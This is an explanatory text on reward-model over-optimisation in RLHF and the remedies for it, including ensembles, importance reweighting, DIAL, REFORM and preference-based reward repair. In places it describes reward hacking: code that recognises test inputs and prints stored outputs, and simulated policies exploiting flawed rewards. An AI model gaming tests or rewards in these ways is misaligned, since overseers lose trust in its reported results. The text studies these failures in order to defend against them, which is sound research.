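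An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained for the same task with something varied between them, such as their random starting parameters or the sample of labels. The models tend to score familiar answers similarly because they learned from similar examples. The labels don't force them to agree on an unfamiliar answer, so widely spread scores are a warning that the scores are unreliable.

*Pessimistic scoring* gives such answers a lower reward. Developers can use the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtract a penalty for the variance:

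r_pess(x) = m(x) − λ v(x)

where m(x) is the average of the models' scores for the answer x, v(x) is the average squared distance of those scores from m(x), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three reward models score three answers to the man with chest pain, and λ is 0.5:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | With variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to get emergency help | 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
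| Medical-sounding nonsense | 3.0, 0.6, 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.6 | 0.93 |
| Confidently blames a muscle | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The plain average ranks the nonsense above the good advice because one model greatly overrates it. Both pessimistic scores reverse that order. But neither helps with the third answer, which all three models overrate by a similar amount.

Pessimism can also suppress good behaviour. If the second answer were excellent and two of the models had underrated it, the penalty would be the same. The order of the first two answers changes only when λ is above about 0.35, and an engineer can't determine from the scores alone whether it should change.

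*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models on language models, both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished answers. Ensembles reduced over-optimisation and did better than single reward models. They worked best when their members were pretrained separately, from different random seeds, and less well when only the later training on preferences differed. But some exploits still worked because every model in the ensemble made similar errors.

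Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much shared errors matter. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between them, the error of their average score has variance

σ² (1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J)

and the expected variance between the models' scores, or their disagreement, is

σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

For five models with σ² = 1:

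| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The average's error variance and the models' disagreement always add up to σ². As the models' errors become more alike, the average gets less accurate, but the models disagree less and so appear more certain. Adding models hardly helps, since at a correlation of 0.5 averaging even a hundred is slightly less accurate than averaging two independent ones. The five networks that McKinney and colleagues averaged gave false high scores in different places, which favours averaging. Language models from different developers may not differ in this way. Afrin and Shihab cite recent studies that found correlated failures across large model families.

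A better statistic on the same scores cannot solve the problem either. Three reward models could score an answer 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 because they correctly judged a good answer, or because they all overrated a bad one by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence or further assumptions about the errors.

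The outside evidence can be misleading too. If researchers treat a stronger model's score as the true quality and subtract it from each ensemble member's score, any error in the stronger model appears in every difference and looks like an error the whole ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab remove this effect by using two outside measures with independent errors. They calculate a set of differences from each measure and take the covariance between the two sets, in which the measures' own errors cancel on average. They suggest pairing an exact program with a separate judge, since two related language models would probably share mistakes.

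If the errors have light tails and variance v, the quality of the answer chosen by best-of-n selection falls short of the best available by at most 2√(2v log n) on average. Raising n from 16 to 256 increases this limit by a factor of 1.4. In the five-model example, raising the correlation between the models' errors from 0 to 0.5 triples v and increases the limit by a factor of 1.7. Making the errors less correlated can therefore help more than sampling fewer answers.

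Running five large reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less. The models can share one network and differ only in their final layers, or in small trainable additions called LoRA adapters. A comparison cited in *UMM-RM* found the adapters more effective against exploitation. Another option is to average the parameters of several reward models into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one member. *UMM-RM* cites work in which this improved reliability on unfamiliar data. However, averaging generally works only for networks that started from the same pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that separately pretrained models make better ensembles. An averaged network also gives only one score, so disagreement between the models can't be measured and penalised.

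*RewardUQ* (2026) lists ways to estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. One trains a network to predict both a reward and its variance, which captures noise in the labels, not unfamiliarity. If physicians split evenly over whether to ask the man another question first, the predicted variance should be high however many such cases they have labelled. Penalising it would push the policy away from contested answers as well as unfamiliar ones. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses uncertainty estimates from an ensemble or a prompted language model to train the policy, so its method also depends on how well those estimates track the actual errors.

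### Reweighting the labels towards the current policy

A reward model trained on the starting policy's answers may fit the current policy's answers less well. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model without new labels, giving more weight to existing comparisons between answers that the current policy would be likely to produce.

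The weights follow from rewriting an average. Let z be a labelled comparison, ℓ(z) the reward model's loss on it, and P_old(z) and P_new(z) its probabilities under the starting policy and the current one. Developers want a low average loss under the current policy, which is

Σ P_new(z) ℓ(z) = Σ P_old(z) × [P_new(z)/P_old(z)] × ℓ(z)

The right-hand side is an average over the old data, with each comparison multiplied by the ratio in brackets, called its *importance weight*. A comparison arises when a user sends the prompt x, the policy writes answers a and b, and an expert prefers a, so its probability is

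P(z) = p(x) π(a|x) π(b|x) P(a preferred to b)

The prompt's probability and the expert's preference don't depend on the policy, so they cancel in the ratio:

w = π_new(a|x) π_new(b|x) / [π_old(a|x) π_old(b|x)]

If training has made response a three times as likely and response b half as likely, their comparison gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The weight leaves out the prompts and the experts' standard because it assumes that neither has changed, so the method corrects only for shift caused by changes in the policy.

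Reweighting matters because a real network can't fit every comparison equally well, and the weights determine which ones it fits best. With unlimited labels, a network that could match the experts everywhere would do so under any positive weights.

The method fails where the labelled data have no coverage, because it can only reweight comparisons that exist. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the mathematical condition holds, but a finite dataset still has gaps. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain nonsense answer once in a million times. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons, or 200,000 answers, has only an 18% chance of containing it. If it does appear and the current policy writes it 10% of the time, that comparison gets a weight of around 100,000, so its label counts for about as much as all the others together. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on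 the reward model's error that is proportional to the largest weight and, for typical networks, shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the maximum weight is ten times as large, keeping the same bound requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

They therefore flatten the weights to keep training stable. In their language model experiments, they raise the ratio to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of 100,000 into 1.01, so the resulting loss is close to the ordinary one. They also retrain the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples, and each time they make the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty.

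They tested this with a stronger reward model in place of the human judge. On a summarisation task, over three runs with a 1-billion-parameter language model, the judge preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% after three rounds of the new method. On a chatbot task, the same model improved only from 21.3% to 24.5%.

A further experiment suggests that the weights account for the smaller part of the gain:

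| Training | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model produced about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining 4 points come from a single run, and standard training had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs. Weakening the KL penalty alone didn't match the full method, so when and how the reference changes seems to matter. The evidence for the weights is clearer in a two-dimensional toy problem, where Ackermann and colleagues didn't flatten them. Standard training stalled on that problem, while three rounds of reweighting brought the policy close to the best one.

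### Training features that look alike in old and new data

Developers often have plenty of new answers but no labels for them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes DIAL, a method that uses these unlabelled answers. DIAL trains one language model with two outputs. The first is an ordinary reward, learned from the labelled comparisons. The second, called the critic, measures how much the labelled and unlabelled data differ in the model's internal representation, or *embedding*.

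Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the critic learns to give labelled data higher values than unlabelled data, with a limit on how steeply its values may change. The largest average gap it can achieve under this limit is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the points of one dataset must move to match the other. In the second step, the language model learns embeddings that shrink this gap while still fitting the labels. If this succeeds, English and Korean answers occupy the same region, and a reward learned from English labels should work for both.

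A reward model trained on English comparisons for questions about legal advice was right on 60% of the Korean ones. DIAL raised this to 68%, close to the 69% from training on Korean labels. DIAL helped much less when the new task was harder. A reward model trained on short fragments of student arguments had a rank correlation of 0.508 with human scores for whole essays. DIAL raised this to 0.556, whereas training on labelled essays gave 0.855.

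Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL while training a policy. The prompts were harmful or harmless questions, and the true reward was whether the policy correctly refused or answered them. After each pass of policy training, they sampled new answers from the policy and adapted the reward model to them as unlabelled data. Over three runs, the true reward rose faster than with a frozen reward model, and the final policy did better on held-out prompts. This is encouraging because the reward model adapted to the policy's new answers without new labels. But the task was narrow, with a clear right action for every prompt, and they did not compare this approach with using fresh human labels.

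DIAL may also be unreliable when the policy has changed a lot. If the embeddings of two datasets have exactly the same distribution, then any reward calculated from them does too. Suppose the reward model gives high scores to the preferred answers, which make up half of the answers in a set of comparisons, but 90% of the policy's answers are now bad. If the embeddings matched perfectly, half of the policy's answers would get high scores, including many bad ones. DIAL is therefore safest when the new data contain roughly the same mix of good and bad answers as the labelled data.

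Wu and Choudhury describe another way a model can match the data wrongly. Suppose the labelled task is to pick the vegetable out of a group of fruits, and the new task is to pick the fruit out of a group of vegetables. The model could give fruits in one task the same embeddings as vegetables in the other, or it could align the words themselves and learn to prefer whatever is not a fruit. That rule fits all the labels but fails on every new example. Wu and Choudhury recommend more varied unlabelled data, which makes such shortcuts harder to sustain.

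### Choosing what the experts label next

New labels can correct errors that reusing the old ones would not reveal. Cabi and colleagues used them to remove delusions from their stacking reward, and Christiano and colleagues collected them throughout training. Researchers still have to choose which behaviour to show the experts, since a random sample may consist mostly of cases the reward model already scores correctly.

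*Active querying* selects cases by their expected value, usually those on which the members of an ensemble disagree most. In the chest-pain example, this would send a physician the nonsense answer but not the answer that blames a muscle, although the muscle answer is more urgent to correct. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving tried active querying with language reward models in 2022 and found it no better than random selection. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

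Better results come from *world models*, which predict what will happen next in an environment and not how good it is. A policy can exploit these as well, for example by walking through a wall that the model wrongly treats as open. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, repaired such models with comparisons between two imagined sequences, where the label says which is more realistic. They began the sequences either at random places or mostly at places where an ensemble disagreed:

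| Puzzle and measure | Labels | Before | Random queries | Uncertainty-based queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sliding puzzle, error | 100,000 | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Large sliding puzzle, error | 100,000 | 3.97 | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Sokoban, error | 100,000 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| 10 × 10 maze, correct predictions | 1,600 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |

Choosing queries by uncertainty halved the error on the small sliding puzzle but made little difference on the large one. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, random queries made the model worse, perhaps because training on them changed predictions that were already right. The labels came from a program that knew the true answer, so real annotators would probably do worse.

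These models had seen too few examples of some situations, and separately trained networks are likely to disagree about them. Reward models that learned the same bias from the same labels will not show it through disagreement. Active querying based on disagreement should therefore be better at correcting gaps in the data than a preference for confident answers found throughout the dataset.

### Searching for answers that the model mis-scores

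A developer can also look for errors directly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, developed a method called REFORM, which uses the reward model to find its own mistakes:

1. Train one policy to write answers people prefer, and another, on reversed labels, to write answers they reject.
2. Have the first policy write an answer word by word, each time choosing from its likeliest next words one that lowers the reward. The result should be a good answer with a low score.
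3. Do the opposite with the second policy to get a bad answer with a high score.
4. Keep the new good answer if it scores below the original bad one, and keep the new bad answer if it scores above the original good one.
5. Add these pairs to the training data with the correct preference and retrain the reward model.

The search covers only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work by Pathmanathan suggests have the most influence on training. On one of the two datasets, that is about 2,100 of 42,537 pairs. The researchers tested the retrained models on answers with added length, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. The models were more robust on average and no less accurate on ordinary pairs. The researchers also report that policies kept their quality when the retrained reward model was used for training or best-of-n selection.

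The method avoids human labels by assuming that the first policy's answers are good and the second's are bad. This assumption is less reliable for answers selected for their low scores. Suppose 95% of the first policy's answers are good, and the reward model gives low scores to 2% of the good answers and 80% of the bad ones. Then 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9% of the first policy's answers are good but score low, and 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% are bad and score low. The method would treat all these low scores as mistakes, but about two thirds of them would be correct, and retraining on those answers as good would teach the reward model to prefer bad answers.

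Pathmanathan and Huang asked GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 whether the answers still belonged to their intended class. By that measure, REFORM found mis-scored good answers more effectively than random edits or prompts about particular attributes, and did about as well as those methods on bad answers. But language models could share the reward model's mistakes. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label the answers the search finds, which would avoid relying on language models' judgments while still focusing experts' time on suspicious cases. This extra labeling seems well worthwhile for medical advice.

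### Repairing a hand-written reward

Experts' comparisons can also correct a hand-written reward. In Preference-Based Reward Repair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the hand-written reward and add a learned correction g. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward, compare its behaviour with that of a *reference policy*, and refit g to all the comparisons so far. The reference policy here only supplies a contrast, and in their experiments even a randomly initialised one worked about as well.

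The loss for g has three parts:

comparison loss + λ₁ × [g(A)² + g(B)², averaged over pairs the original reward ranked correctly] + λ₂ × [g(better recording)², averaged over pairs it ranked wrongly]

Here g(A) is the total correction over a recording A. The second part penalises changes where the original reward was already right. The third favours lowering the reward for bad behaviour over raising it for good behaviour. For example, suppose the original reward gives 10 to a recording in which cars block a motorway entrance and 6 to one in which traffic merges smoothly. Raising the second to 11 or lowering the first to 5 would correct the order, but the third part penalises only the first change. Both penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate, so the labels can override them.

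The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks, each with a reward that policies were known to exploit:

| Task | What the hand-written reward left out or got wrong | What the policy learned | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | It ignored the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when few people were infected | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | It put treatment costs before health | Saving money at the patient's expense | 1,521 |
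| Motorway traffic | It rewarded average speed | Blocking the entrance so that cars already on the motorway could drive fast | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | It rewarded tomatoes that merely looked watered | Staying on a square that made them all look watered | 361 |

Policies trained on the repaired rewards did at least as well as those from every other method tested, including learning a reward from scratch. In every task except traffic, repair was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round.

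The tomato task shows why the choice of comparisons mattered. A rival method also learned a correction, but its comparisons used pairs from its own policy on which an ensemble disagreed. That policy went straight to the misleading square, so the comparisons covered only the tomatoes along the way, and the reward for the rest of the grid never improved. Comparing with a different policy added behaviour that the current policy would never have produced. Learning the reward from scratch had a different problem. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward was high for entering any tomato's square, whether or not the tomato still needed water, so the policy stayed on one square.

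Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then ran a relearning test on three of the tasks. New policies trained on the frozen rewards performed close to the best achievable, and in the pandemic task longer training improved them further. But in the insulin task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, presumably because the policy reached behaviour that no comparison covered. The researchers advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but the repaired reward is then only known to work for a given amount of optimisation.

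The method also needs a starting reward that is good enough to repair. When the researchers started from a randomly initialised network in the tomato task, the method did not recover a near-optimal policy, and they suggest learning from scratch in such cases. All the comparisons came from a program with access to the true reward. The results were similar when the program made slightly more mistakes but got worse when the noise doubled. At that level, a pair the program would previously have labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

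### What the remedies cost in labels

Most of these studies report how many new judgements they used, though the tasks are too different for a direct ranking:

| Method | New judgements | Main requirement or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles and pessimistic scoring | None | Errors must differ between models |
| Off-policy corrected reward modelling | None | The old labels must cover what the policy now does |
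| DIAL | None for the new data | Needs many new answers, and may match them wrongly |
| REFORM | None | Assumes that each policy writes the intended kind of answer |
| RENEW | 1,600 for mazes, 100,000 for harder puzzles | The ensemble must disagree where it is wrong |
| Preference-Based Reward Repair | 361 to 6,241 per round | Needs an informative hand-written reward |

No human expert supplied any of the new judgements in the last two rows. One round of 1,521 comparisons for insulin dosing would take an expert about 137 hours at the 5.4 minutes per example that Lyu and colleagues' physicians spent. The method compares every recording from one policy with every recording from the other, so an expert might need less time if they ranked the recordings instead. Richer labels can also reduce the number needed. Cabi and colleagues' robot learned to insert a USB key from about 165 sketches, each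 labelling a whole episode.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues show how inefficient comparisons can be. Without targeted queries, their method needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy of a world model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. A comparison provides at most one bit of information, while a transition includes the entire next state. Comparisons make sense when transitions are expensive or dangerous to record, as with near-accidents in driving.

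### Learned rewards or programmatic checks

Some engineers prefer to have a program check the result instead of using a reward model, and the case for this is strong. A program applies the same rule to familiar and unfamiliar answers, and it doesn't depend on a labelled sample that new data could drift away from. It needs no ensemble or relabelling, and when someone finds a fault, an engineer can read the rule and correct it.

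But a program can consistently apply the wrong rule. The four hand-written rewards that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired had no prediction error, yet policies exploited all four. A reward model tends to fail on behaviour that the labels left out, while a program tends to fail on behaviour that its programmer didn't foresee, and training can lead a policy to either kind.

This problem is more serious when the program can check less of the intended reward. When a sum has one correct answer and the reasoning doesn't matter, the program can check nearly all of that reward. Tests for computer code cover only some inputs, so code that recognised those inputs and printed stored results would pass without solving the task. For the man with chest pain, a program could check that the answer includes 119, Japan's ambulance number, but "Don't call 119 unless it still hurts tomorrow" would pass.

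No simple program can decide whether medical advice is sound, a legal argument is convincing or a summary is faithful, and using a language model to decide makes the reward depend on a trained network again. Developers must therefore choose between a learned reward and a program that checks something easier, such as length or format. Such a program can reward poor work, as NVIDIA found with the badly written summary that met its word limit.

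Combining test results with a reward model's score often works better than using either alone. But adding the two rewards has the same weakness as a weighted rubric, since a high score for clear code could make up for failing the tests. Setting the whole reward to zero when code fails its tests prevents this if the tests are reliable. If they sometimes reject correct code, the policy will learn to avoid good solutions, and the reward model can't correct that.

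Reward repair is another way to combine a program with comparisons. The program supplies what its author knows, and the comparisons add some of what the author missed. Developers can also use a program outside the reward, on tasks with exact answers, to measure how often all the members of an ensemble make the same mistake, which can't be detected from disagreement between them. This measurement is of little use for predicting errors in medical advice, which may be quite different, so experts still have to judge a sample of what the trained policy writes for such tasks.
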